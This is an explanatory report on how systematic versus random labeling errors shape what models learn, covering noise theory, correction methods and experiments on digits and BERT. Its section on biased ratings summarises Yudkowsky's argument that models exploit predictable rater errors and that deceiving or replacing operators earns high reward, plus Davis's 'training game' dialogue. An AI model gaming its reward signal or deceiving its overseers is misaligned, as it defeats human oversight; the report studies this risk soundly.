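# How Consistent Errors in Training Supervision Shape What Models Learn

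## What makes an error in supervision systematic?

Developers train most machine-learning models by collecting inputs, attaching a signal about the right output to each one, and adjusting the model until its outputs agree with the signals. These signals are called supervision. They include the label "spam" on an email, a person's summary of a news article, a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, and the reward a program gets for winning a game. People or other models produce the supervision, and some of it is wrong.

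In this report, a label is wrong if it differs from the intended behavior, meaning what the designers want the model to do on that input, whatever the training data contain. The noise rate of a dataset is the share of its training examples with wrong labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labeling as a kind of measurement and allows that on some tasks, such as hate-speech detection, the true label may differ from one annotator to the next. On such tasks, a disagreement between annotators becomes an error only once the designers have decided whose judgment the model should follow.

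An error in supervision is systematic if a learner could predict it from the input or the output, and could therefore reproduce it. An error is random if neither its occurrence nor its direction can be predicted from the input. The noise rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so it is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, a model can learn little from them except that the labels are slightly unreliable. If they all fall on one recognizable kind of input, the model can learn the mistake as though it were part of the task.

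### How supervision gets into a model

Developers train language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In a later stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair requests with target answers and train the model to be more likely to produce those answers word for word.

Training needs a number to push down, and the usual one is cross-entropy. For a single example it equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the label in the data. The loss is near zero when the model was confident in that label and large when it was confident in something else. Now take a group of inputs that the model cannot tell apart, and let a share *q* of them carry the label "positive". If the model predicts "positive" with probability *p* on all of them, its average loss is

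L(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at exactly *p* = *q*. Intended behavior appears nowhere in this formula. A model that minimizes cross-entropy matches the labels it received, at the frequencies at which it received them, mistakes included.

Preference training is less direct. A rater reads two outputs for the same request and picks the one they think is better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of output raters tend to pick. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. This can amplify errors, because training against a score pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, whereas fine-tuning tends to copy a mistake about as often as it occurs in the targets. If raters favor confident answers too much, the model may end up more confident than any output they saw.

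### Kinds of label error, in order of structure

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) arranges the standard models of label error by how much information the corrupting process may use.

Uniform flips are the least systematic errors. Every label has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the input and the true class. A clerk who hits the wrong key once in fifty entries makes errors of this sort. When there are more than two classes, researchers often simulate uniform flips by redrawing some labels at random. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes one convention in which the redraw includes the true class. With ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels are therefore correct by chance, and the noise rate is only nine tenths of the share redrawn.

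Class-conditional noise depends only on an item's true class. A table can represent it, with the entry in row *i* and column *j* giving the probability that an item of class *i* receives label *j*. For example, volunteers sorting photographs might label a fifth of the huskies "wolf" but almost never label a wolf "husky". *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) attributes such noise in crowdsourced image labeling to the similarity between classes. In the extreme case, the errors go in only one direction, as in a fraud register that misses many fraudulent customers but never lists an honest one.

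With input-dependent noise, two items of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the distribution of the recorded label as P(ỹ | *x*, *y*), where *x* is the input, *y* the true label and ỹ the label in the dataset. For example, according to Google's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (2020), side views of the Honda Civic and the Honda Accord get mixed up more often than front views. The same article contrasts this with the artificial noise used in laboratory studies, which usually treats every member of a class alike. Chew and colleagues similarly criticize methods for repairing noisy labels, many of which assume random or class-conditional flips because the real mechanisms are poorly understood. Much of the reassuring evidence about label noise therefore concerns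 its milder forms.

Adversarial errors are introduced on purpose. For example, a spammer might open a hundred accounts and report his own messages as "not spam". In what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, the adversary can alter only randomly selected examples, but chooses their labels and can take earlier examples into account. If the adversary also picks the examples, within a fixed limit, Diochnos calls this poisoning rather than noise.

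Researchers divide these groups differently. Diochnos groups input-dependent noise with class-conditional noise, as structured but still random, and keeps a separate category for adversaries. An older survey by Frénay and Verleysen separates input-dependent errors from those that depend only on the class. For understanding what a model learns, the names matter less than a test that applies to any of these groups.

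### The predictability test

An error in supervision is systematic if a learner could predict it from what it sees in training. An error people make for a regular reason doesn't count if that reason leaves no trace in the training data.

In Chew and colleagues' model, an annotator's error on an item is the sum of three parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses. In their example, two people check claims. Both have trouble with "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression", a false claim that is easy to mark "unverifiable". On a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one annotator is always right and the other always wrong, because only one has the medical knowledge. An annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth gets that claim wrong once because of tiredness or distraction.

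The lapse about Venus fails the test, so it is random error. The coffee mistake passes if other claims of the same kind get the same wrong answer, because the text shows what kind of claim it is. The vitamin D annotator's mistakes are regular, and Chew and colleagues rightly call them systematic, but a model in training is usually given the claim and the label without the annotator's name. If fifty annotators with unrelated blind spots share the work at random, much of the regularity disappears. If one annotator labels everything, or all fifty follow the same faulty instructions, the mistakes are tied to certain inputs and the model can learn them.

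An error can also be partly predictable. A model can learn that one in five huskies is labeled "wolf", which gives it the rate and direction of the error, but it can't predict which huskies will be mislabeled. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will still answer "husky", but if it picks answers at random according to its probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it will answer "wolf" about a fifth of the time.

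In a hypothetical example, raters mark two sets of 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative and get 50 labels wrong in each set. Each set includes 50 sarcastic reviews, such as "Wonderful, it broke on the first day", all of which are actually negative. In the first set, the errors are slips scattered across all the reviews. In the second, the raters' only mistake was to take sarcasm literally, so they marked all 50 sarcastic reviews positive. The table shows what a model would do if it learned all the regularities in the labels and nothing else.

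| | Scattered slips | Sarcasm marked positive |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong labels among the 50 sarcastic reviews | 2 or 3 | 50 |
| Prediction with the lowest loss on a sarcastic review | "negative", with probability 0.95 | "positive", with probability 1 |
| Accuracy on new reviews, against correct labels | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on new reviews, against labels from the same raters | 95% | 100% |

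The model can learn only to be slightly less confident from the scattered errors. A large network might memorize the 50 errors individually, but that gives it no rule to apply to new reviews. It can learn a rule from the other set in two ways. A weak model that cannot recognize sarcasm will rely on the cheerful words, and the wrong labels never correct it. A strong model that recognizes sarcasm can learn that sarcastic reviews count as positive, and it will then give the same answers as the weak model.

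Developers often test a model on held-out examples that the same raters labeled. The bottom row of the table shows that such a test would rank the model with the real defect above the one without it. The defective model's error rate can also exceed 5%. On a forum where three posts in ten are sarcastic, it would get 30% wrong.

Errors can also follow a pattern only part of the time. If the raters had misread only 20 of the 50 sarcastic reviews, the lowest-loss prediction on sarcasm would be "positive" with probability 0.4, so the most probable answer would still be right. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that when errors are concentrated where they can shift the boundary between classes, their location affects classification more than their number.

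### The dispute over biased ratings

The distinction matters more when developers use human judgment to teach a model what people value than it does for sarcastic product reviews. In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gives a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the board, will kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. In item 20 of the edition hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".

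Yudkowsky argues that training data of this kind record what raters approve of, which overlaps with what people want but differs from it in patterned ways. The best predictor of the ratings therefore includes this pattern. He stresses that this comes from the environment, not from a flaw in the learner, so a better learner would just find the pattern sooner. A system that searches hard for highly rated outputs will tend to find outputs that raters mistakenly rate too highly, and Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing what the raters reward "kills them". In a neighboring item, he adds that deceiving or replacing the human operators is itself a way to obtain high reward.

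One can accept that raters err in regular ways and that a model will learn some of those errors, and still doubt the fatal outcome. That outcome also requires a very capable system that maximizes its learned target without restraint.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the pessimist, Doomimir, argues much as Yudkowsky does that raters will make mistakes, so training will favor "playing the training game", that is, modeling the process that gives out rewards instead of adopting the values its designers intended. The optimist, Simplicia, grants that this is plausible as philosophy but cannot reconcile it with the finding in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) that image classifiers can learn well even when wrong labels far outnumber right ones. In her example, networks learn to read handwritten digits from twenty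 noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

Simplicia also points to small networks that train on part of the addition table in modular (clock) arithmetic and learn a method that works for the rest of the table, although countless other functions fit the same training data. Training evidently tends to produce some solutions more than others, and the intended one can be among them. The hope would be that the same holds for ratings, so that "do what people want" is easier to learn than "do what people want, except where raters slip". Simplicia adds that some failures are easy to fix. A game-playing program trained to fetch a coin that always lay at the right edge of the level may learn to run right instead, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes is enough to fix this. Doomimir answers that someone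 has to foresee the particular failure in order to fix it, and that with a powerful enough system it would be too late to fix the failure after seeing it.

The coin data were correct but fit two rules equally well, so a few new examples could distinguish the rules. The labels on the sarcastic reviews contradict the intended rule, and a few correct labels would be outnumbered. Simplicia states a similar condition for the digits: the correct label must stay somewhat more common than the most common wrong one. Her twenty noisy labels meet it because she assumes they are spread evenly over ten digits, so two of them are right by chance. With the one clean label, that makes three correct labels against two for each wrong digit. Yudkowsky's raters would meet the condition wherever they are usually right, but fail it on any recognizable kind of case where they are usually wrong. Neither text settles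 the empirical questions of how often each happens in real ratings and how hard a trained system pushes toward the bad cases. In Davis's scene, the doorbell rings before Doomimir has answered the point about label noise. Simplicia guesses that both results may be possible, for different kinds of systems.

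## Which labeling errors does more data cancel out, in theory?

Simplicia's guess fits the mathematics. For any kind of input a model can recognize, more data cancels out the labeling errors if the right answer receives more labels than the wrong one, and entrenches them if it doesn't. The theory of label noise describes when that condition holds and how much extra data is needed to benefit.

### Errors at the same rate everywhere

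Suppose a task has two classes, positive and negative, and a model cannot tell a certain group of inputs apart. From here on, let *p* be the share of these inputs that are truly positive, and let *q* again be the share labeled "positive". Often *p* lies between 0 and 1 because the input doesn't determine the answer. For example, of two patients with identical scans, one may have the disease and the other not. The best answer for the group is "positive" if *p* is above one half and "negative" if it is below. A model that minimizes cross-entropy learns *q*, so it favors the best answer when *q* is on the same side of one half as *p*.

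Suppose annotators flip every label with the same probability *r*, whatever the input. A "positive" label then belongs either to a true positive they left alone or to a true negative they flipped:

*q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*r*)*p* + *r*.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½).

As long as *r* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*r* is positive and the better answer still gets most of the labels. For example, with *r* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, *q* is 0.66. At *r* = ½ the labels are coin tosses, and above that the wrong answer gets most of them.

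Flipped labels shrink the better answer's lead, and a smaller lead takes more data to detect. In the example, the lead drops from 0.4 to 0.16, which is 40% of its original size. Chance fluctuations in a share shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller lead takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many examples. In general, a flip rate of *r* multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2*r*)², which reaches 100 at a flip rate of 45% and 2,500 at 49%.

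This rule of thumb is nearly exact when *p* is close to one half, but too low when the clean labels are almost unanimous. At *p* = 0.9, a majority vote among five clean labels finds the better answer 99% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, reaching 99% takes about fifty labels.

The argument for groups of inputs also applies to whole rules. In his survey, Diochnos proves a result of Angluin and Laird from 1988: under uniform flips at rate *r*, the rate at which a rule disagrees with the noisy labels equals *r* + (1 − 2*r*) times its true error rate. At *r* = 0.3, a rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 32% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 10% disagrees with 34%. The gap is narrower, but the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels. Given enough examples, a held-out test with such labels therefore ranks models correctly, whereas the test on sarcastic reviews ranked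 them in the wrong order.

Angluin and Laird also calculated a sufficient sample size. Let a learner choose among *H* candidate rules, one of them perfect, and pick the one with the fewest disagreements. Its true error will be below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2*H*/*δ*) / [*ε*²(1 − 2*r*)²].

With 1,000 candidates and both *ε* and *δ* at 0.05, this comes to about 8,500 examples when the labels are clean and about 53,000 when *r* is 0.3. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a better bound, in which the number of examples grows with 1/*ε* instead of 1/*ε*². When there are infinitely many candidates, a measure of the family's flexibility replaces ln *H*, and the dependence on the flip rate remains.

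Even with enough data, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take too long to be practical. A parity rule, for example, labels a string of bits by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. According to Diochnos, nobody knows an efficient way to learn parity rules from uniformly noisy labels, and cryptographers have built systems on the belief that none exists.

Some learning methods also fail to benefit from more data. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two overlapping classes, one with 90% of the examples, and flipped 30% of the labels. Two methods performed well as the dataset grew: nearest neighbors, which takes a vote among the most similar training examples, and support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin. The error rate of linear discriminant analysis stayed clearly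 above the best possible. This method estimates the share and the average of each class directly from the labels, and the flips make the rare class look like 34% of the data instead of 10%. The resulting boundary is parallel to the right one but usually in the wrong place, however many examples there are.

### When annotators miss one class more than the other

Now let the flip rate depend on the true class. Let *r*₊ be the share of true positives that annotators label negative, and *r*₋ the share of true negatives they label positive. The same bookkeeping gives

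*q* = (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋)*p* + *r*₋.

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that a model trained to estimate class probabilities from such labels arrives at this value. If the two rates sum to less than one, *q* still rises with *p*, so the model ranks inputs correctly from least to most likely positive. But it no longer draws the line in the right place. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show, *q* crosses one half where

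*p* = (½ − *r*₋) / (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋).

Suppose a fraud register misses 40% of fraudulent customers and never lists an honest one. The threshold for flagging a customer, measured in the true probability of fraud, rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A customer with a 75% chance of being a fraudster has a 45% chance of being listed (*q* = 0.45), so the model clears him. More records from the same register only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.45.

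The missed frauds change the model's answers only in ambiguous cases, those with *p* between 0.5 and 0.83. If every customer's file showed conclusively whether there was fraud, the missed frauds would change no answers. That stops being true once the register misses more than half of the frauds, because the threshold then lies above 1 and the model never predicts fraud. The information is still in the data, however. Diochnos points out that one of the two error rates can exceed one half, provided their sum stays below one.

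Developers who know the rates can undo the shift. The simplest way is to move the cutoff. A true probability of one half corresponds to *q* = (1 − *r*₊ + *r*₋)/2, which is 0.3 for the fraud register, so the developers should flag every customer whose learned probability exceeds 0.3. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the mistakes during training can make the same correction. For the fraud register, a mistake on an example labeled "fraud" would count 0.7 and one on an example labeled "honest" 0.3. The "fraud" examples get more weight because their labels are always right, while a customer labeled "honest" may be a fraud.

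Their other method replaces the loss itself. Let ℓ₊ be the loss that a prediction would incur if the true label were positive, and ℓ₋ the loss if it were negative. The corrected losses are

for a "positive" label: [(1 − *r*₋)ℓ₊ − *r*₊ℓ₋] / (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋),

for a "negative" label: [(1 − *r*₊)ℓ₋ − *r*₋ℓ₊] / (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋).

For the register, these become (ℓ₊ − 0.4ℓ₋)/0.6 and ℓ₋. A true fraud gets the "fraud" label 60% of the time and the "honest" label 40% of the time, so its average corrected loss is ℓ₊ − 0.4ℓ₋ + 0.4ℓ₋ = ℓ₊, the same as with a correct label. An honest customer's corrected loss is always ℓ₋. On average, the model therefore trains as if the labels were clean. But individual corrected losses vary more, and Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows with 1/(1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋). To keep the error the same, the amount of data must grow by roughly the square of that factor, which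 is again 1/(1 − 2*r*)² when the two rates are equal.

### When the error rate depends on the input

Flip rates can also differ from one input to the next. The formula for *q* then holds at each input *x* separately, and it can be rearranged as

*q*(*x*) − ½ = (1 − *r*₊(*x*) − *r*₋(*x*))(*p*(*x*) − ½) + ½(*r*₋(*x*) − *r*₊(*x*)).

The term with *p*(*x*) is the true lead, shrunk by the noise. The rest is a tilt toward whichever class gains more from the errors. In the theorem of Cannings and colleagues, the best answer survives at an input under two conditions. The two flip rates there must sum to less than one, and any tilt toward the wrong class must be smaller than the shrunken lead. For an input that is probably positive, the latter condition reads

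*r*₊(*x*) − *r*₋(*x*) < (2*p*(*x*) − 1)(1 − *r*₊(*x*) − *r*₋(*x*)).

The limit on the sum applies at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* explains that the label must stay informative at each one, and that agreeing with the truth on average is not enough.

Variation in the error rate is not harmful in itself. If annotators mislabel both classes equally often at each input, they could get 5% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones wrong without changing the best answer for any input, although the hard cases would take far more data to learn.

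Cannings and colleagues also bound the error when both conditions hold with some margin. For example, if the two rates never sum to more than 0.6 and the tilt never cancels more than half of the shrunken lead, a classifier's excess error (its error above the lowest achievable) is at most 1/(0.4 × 0.5) = 5 times its excess error in predicting the noisy labels. More data can drive the excess error on the noisy labels toward zero, and the excess error on the true labels then goes to zero too.

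The conditions fail if annotators mislabel most examples of a recognizable kind. More data then makes the wrong answer more likely, by the same formula that makes uniform errors cancel out. If 60% of the labels on sarcastic reviews are wrong, for example, a majority vote among 11 such labels is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. With more data, a model's estimated probability for the wrong answer settles at 0.6, while the chance that the model favors that answer approaches 100%.

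Diochnos shows that the effect of deliberate tampering depends heavily on which labels are changed. Malicious classification noise, in which chance picks the labels an adversary may change, requires no more data than uniform flips, as long as the rate is below one half and a perfect rule is among the candidates. An adversary who also picks the examples can defeat the learner by changing only a small share of the labels. In Diochnos's example, the candidate rules sort inputs into groups and give one answer per group. The adversary selects groups that make up slightly more than 10% of all inputs and flips just over half of the labels in each. These flips change little more than 5% of all labels but leave the learner with an error rate of at least 10%.

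At the other extreme, training on input-dependent errors can, in theory, do a model no harm. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, consider experts whose only difficulty is that the cases are ambiguous. If a tumor has a 70% chance of being malignant, such an expert calls it malignant 70% of the time. The label is wrong in 42% of these cases, but *q* still equals *p*, so the dataset has the same statistical properties as one with correct labels. In a simulation with 500 examples, 24% of the labels were wrong, with most of the errors near the boundary between the classes.

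Errors can even help learning. Suppose annotators go by appearances and, among inputs with *p* = 0.6, mislabel 40% of the true negatives but only 10% of the true positives. Then *q* is 0.7, and the better answer's lead over the other doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Cannings and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbor classifiers can learn faster from labels with this kind of error than from correct ones.

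The votes of several experts can also be worth more than correct labels, because they show how ambiguous each case is. Under Ahfock and McLachlan's model, the votes of *m* experts are worth *m*(1 + *α*)/(*m* + *α*) sets of correct labels, where *α* measures how closely the group's shared impression of a case matches the real odds. If the match is perfect, three experts are worth three sets. With *α* = 4, a hundred experts are worth 4.8 sets, and no number of them is worth more than five, because adding experts cannot average out a misjudgment that they all share. The model assumes that these shared misjudgments differ in direction from case to case. If they all leaned the same way on one kind of tumor, *q* would shift for those tumors and the best answer could change.

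### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

If nobody knows where the errors are, a developer might as well train as though the labels were correct. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Label Noise*. Their central measure, relative signal strength, is how much of the likelier class's lead under clean labels remains under noisy ones. For two classes, it equals (*q* − ½)/(*p* − ½), where *p* and *q* are that class's probabilities under clean and noisy labels, or zero if the noisy labels favor the other class. If every label is flipped with the same probability *r*, the strength is 1 − 2*r* for every input.

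Zhu and colleagues consider two-class tasks in which the strength exceeds some value *κ* on all but a share *ε* of inputs. They show that no learner with only noisy labels can guarantee, across all such tasks, an excess error below the sum of *ε*/2 and a term proportional to 1/(*κ*√*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. Choosing the rule that best fits the noisy labels guarantees an excess error of at most *ε* plus a similar term. More data shrinks the second term in each bound toward zero but doesn't reduce the part with *ε*.

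In the earlier case of raters who took sarcasm literally, *ε* is 5%, and a model trained on the labels as they are loses five points of accuracy. A learner given the list of suspect reviews, but not what was wrong with them, could guess at random on each one and lose two and a half points. That explains the gap between *ε*/2 and *ε*.

This guarantee covers the worst case, for a learner who knows only *ε* and *κ* about the errors. It is compatible with the work of Natarajan and colleagues, whose corrections use known flip rates. Someone who knows how many frauds the register misses should move the cutoff. Zhu and colleagues also assume a limited family of rules that contains the best predictor of the noisy labels. Large neural networks can memorize individual errors, so for practical use Zhu and colleagues trained only a simple linear classifier, on image features a network had learned without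 the noisy labels.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes with labels from human annotators. Their classifier reached 95.7% accuracy even on the worst version, in which 40% of the labels are wrong. They estimate that the noisy labels favor a wrong answer on at most 4% of the images, but call this a conjecture because it rests on comparing two fitted classifiers. If the estimate is about right, the share of images whose errors more data would not cancel out is at most about a tenth of the noise rate.

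With more than two classes, errors can be divided among several wrong labels. If every input has one definite answer, the best answer is unchanged as long as the right label remains the most common one, which is the condition Simplicia gave for digits. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, nearly 90% of the labels can be wrong. The condition is stricter when inputs are ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues prove that noise is harmless for every possible task only if, at each input, all the wrong labels are equally likely and less likely than the right one.

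### Two truths that produce the same data

The conditions in all of these results depend on how the labels differ from the truth, which the learner never sees, so it is often impossible to tell from a dataset alone whether it meets them.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, and 3,000 of them show a shadow. Its readers marked "disease" on 40% of the scans with a shadow and on 20% of the clear ones. The table gives two possible explanations. In both, 20% of the patients are ill and the readers' errors depend only on whether the patient is ill.

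| | Readers err on everyone alike | Readers often miss the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients marked "healthy" | 10% | 50% |
| Healthy patients marked "disease" | 10% | 20% |
| Patients truly ill, of 3,000 with a shadow | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| Patients truly ill, of 7,000 without | 875 | 0 |
| Shadowed scans marked "disease" | 40% | 40% |
| Clear scans marked "disease" | 20% | 20% |
| Best answer for a shadowed scan | "healthy" | "disease" |

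Both columns have the same labels, but the best answers for a shadowed scan are opposite. Ten million more scans labeled by the same readers would give the same two percentages.

Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that noisy data usually do not determine the best classifier when the error rates are unknown. Even if the errors depend only on the true class, the rates are not extreme, and the true class shares are fixed, the data determine the best classifier only when there are exactly two classes of equal size. In every other case, they construct multiple error patterns that fit the data equally well but lead to different decisions.

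The exception arises because the right cutoff for *q*, (1 − *r*₊ + *r*₋)/2, equals the overall share of "positive" labels when half of all inputs are truly positive. The learner can compute that share from the labels. But it has to know that the classes are balanced, and it cannot determine that from noisy labels alone either.

A similar construction gives the strictest limit in Diochnos's survey, a theorem by Kearns and Li about adversaries who can replace both the inputs and labels of examples. Two candidate rules differ only on a rare input that makes up a share *ε* of the data. The adversary adds copies of this input with the opposite label until both labels are equally frequent, which requires control of a share *ε*/(1 + *ε*) of the examples. The learner then sees the same distribution whichever rule is true. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% therefore requires the adversary to control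 less than about 9% of the examples.

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that if the flip rates are known, the true label probabilities can be recovered from the noisy ones. If the rates and the true probabilities are both unknown, more samples determine only their combination. Most correction methods therefore need the rates, as *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) observes. Otherwise, they need further assumptions, clean labels or repeated labels to estimate them.

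A common assumption is that the data include anchor points, inputs that certainly belong to one class. *Dual T* (2020) describes how to estimate the error rates from them. For an input that is certainly negative, the probability of a "positive" label is *r*₋. If the hospital knew that patients with clear scans never have the disease, the 20% of clear scans marked "disease" would all be false alarms, and only the right-hand column would fit.

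Angluin and Laird's learner can estimate the rate of uniform flips, *r*, from noisy data alone, because a perfect rule disagrees with exactly that share of the labels. But the learner has to assume that the flips are uniform and that one of its candidate rules is perfect.

Recent methods also rely on such assumptions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that each label is more common in its own class than in any other. For input-dependent noise, *MIND* (2026) attributes the errors to hidden error modes, each with its own table of flip rates, and needs parts of the data to serve as anchors for those modes. These assumptions may well be true, but someone has to justify them from knowledge of how the labels were produced or check them against correct labels. Biopsies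 of thirty patients with shadowed scans would distinguish between the hospital's two accounts about 95% of the time.

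## What do networks learn from random and from patterned wrong labels?

In laboratory experiments, unlike in the hospital, researchers know the correct labels. They corrupt these labels in a way they choose, train a network on the result and test it against the correct labels. These experiments support the theory's main prediction that networks mostly ignore wrong labels that disagree with one another and copy wrong labels that agree. They also show what happens when a network is large enough to memorize the wrong labels, and how patterned the mistakes of real annotators are.

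### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Rolnick and colleagues, whose result Simplicia cites, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They gave the network each image once with its correct label and then up to 100 more times, each with a label drawn at random from the ten digits. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small convolutional network (a common design for images) still identified 91% of new digits correctly.

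Counting the labels as votes explains this. Of the 101 labels on an image, an average of about 11 are for the right digit (the clean label and a tenth of the random ones) and 10 are for each wrong digit. That lead is so small that the right digit wins the vote on a single image only about one time in six. But a network learns from similar images together. The roughly 6,000 images of sevens have about 66,000 labels of "7" and about 60,000 of each other digit, and chance changes that gap by only a few hundred.

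Wrong labels that agree can mislead a network in smaller numbers than random ones. If every image of a seven came with one clean label and two that read "1", the network would learn to label sevens as ones, because "1" would be their most common label.

Rolnick and colleagues got similar results on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, which has far more classes, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 70% of the time with five random labels for every clean one. Larger networks generally did better with noisy labels. The accuracy of a perceptron, the simplest model they tried on the digits, fell to 40% with a hundred random labels for every clean one, still four times chance.

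The amount of data needed also fits the theory. The network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when random labels outnumbered clean ones ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. The right label's lead shrank from 1/11 to 1/51 of all labels, a factor of 4.6. Under the inverse-square rule, the data should grow by a factor of 4.6², or about 21.

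A network trains on examples in batches and averages the adjustments from each batch. Within a batch, the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made the network more robust to random labels. When they replaced the random labels with their exact average effect, which imitates an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

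### When the wrong labels agree

Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise in which some wrong digits were more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. In three versions of the experiment, the most common wrong label for each digit was the digit that networks most often confuse with it, the one they least often confuse with it, or one chosen at random. The researchers increased the bias until this wrong label was as common as the right one. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were almost equally common. When the most common wrong label was chosen at random, it did slightly more harm than when it was the most easily confused digit.

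In these tests, the wrong labels together far outnumbered the right ones, but no single wrong label was more common than the right one. The networks' robustness is therefore little evidence of how they would handle a wrong label that was more common than the right one. The errors also depended only on the digit, not on the particular image.

In *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested error rates past the point where a wrong label is as common as the correct one. They gave each MNIST image a single label and compared three kinds of error at the same rates. Uniform errors could be any other digit. Neighbor errors were always the next digit up, so a mislabeled 5 always became a 6. The third kind came from another network's predictions, so images were more likely to be mislabeled as digits they resembled.

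With 30% of the labels wrong, networks did well under all three kinds of error. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy collapsed under neighbor errors, because images of a 5 were labeled 6 about as often as 5. Uniform errors, which were spread over nine wrong digits, had little effect at that rate. Errors drawn from another network did more harm than uniform errors but less than neighbor errors.

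Xie and colleagues also checked the probabilities behind the answers. These came close to the frequencies of the labels, as the cross-entropy formula predicts.

### Memorizing the exceptions

When each image has only one label, a network can also memorize the errors. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit arbitrary labels almost perfectly if trained for long enough, according to Dawei Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (2025). A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything it can apply to new inputs.

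Networks tend to fit the common pattern before the exceptions because all examples adjust the same weights. Suppose a network is learning to sort news stories by topic. Thousands of correctly labeled sports stories push the weights in nearly the same direction, so the network learns their shared pattern early. A sports story randomly labeled "business" pushes the weights in a direction that would raise the loss on most stories like it. Once the network fits the other stories well, they change the weights little, and most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions. The network can then lower its loss further only by learning the exceptions one at a time.

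Zhu observed this sequence in BERT, a pretrained language model, on 108,000 news stories in four topics. With 40% of the training labels randomly wrong, accuracy on correctly labeled test stories peaked quickly and then fell as BERT memorized the errors. When Zhu stopped training near the peak, even 70% wrong labels reduced accuracy by only about 10%. At that rate, "sports" was still the most common label on sports stories, at 30% compared with about 23% for each of the other topics.

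Zhu located the peak using held-out stories whose labels were just as noisy. This works because, as Angluin and Laird's formula implies, random errors don't change how models rank. Rolnick and colleagues got essentially the same results when they put the random labels on new images instead of repeating the old ones, so their findings didn't depend on the same image having contradictory labels.

Stopping training early helps with random errors because they are exceptions, and a network tends to learn common patterns first. But if annotators make the same mistake on every input of a recognizable kind, the mistake is a common pattern too, and a network can learn it as early as it learns the correct labels.

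### Errors that rules and people make

Zhu also trained BERT on news stories in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages, using labels assigned by simple rules. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to stories that mentioned an African country or capital. This rule mislabels a story about a football match in Nairobi because the text names a capital. About half of the Hausa training labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 35% compared with training on correct labels.

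The losses on individual stories show why. Zhu paired wrong labels with right ones and compared their losses at the point when training stopped. With 70% random errors in the English stories, the wrong label had the higher loss in about 96% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 77% for Yorùbá and 65% for Hausa, whose labels came from rules. BERT had learned many of the rules' mistakes almost as readily as the correct labels.

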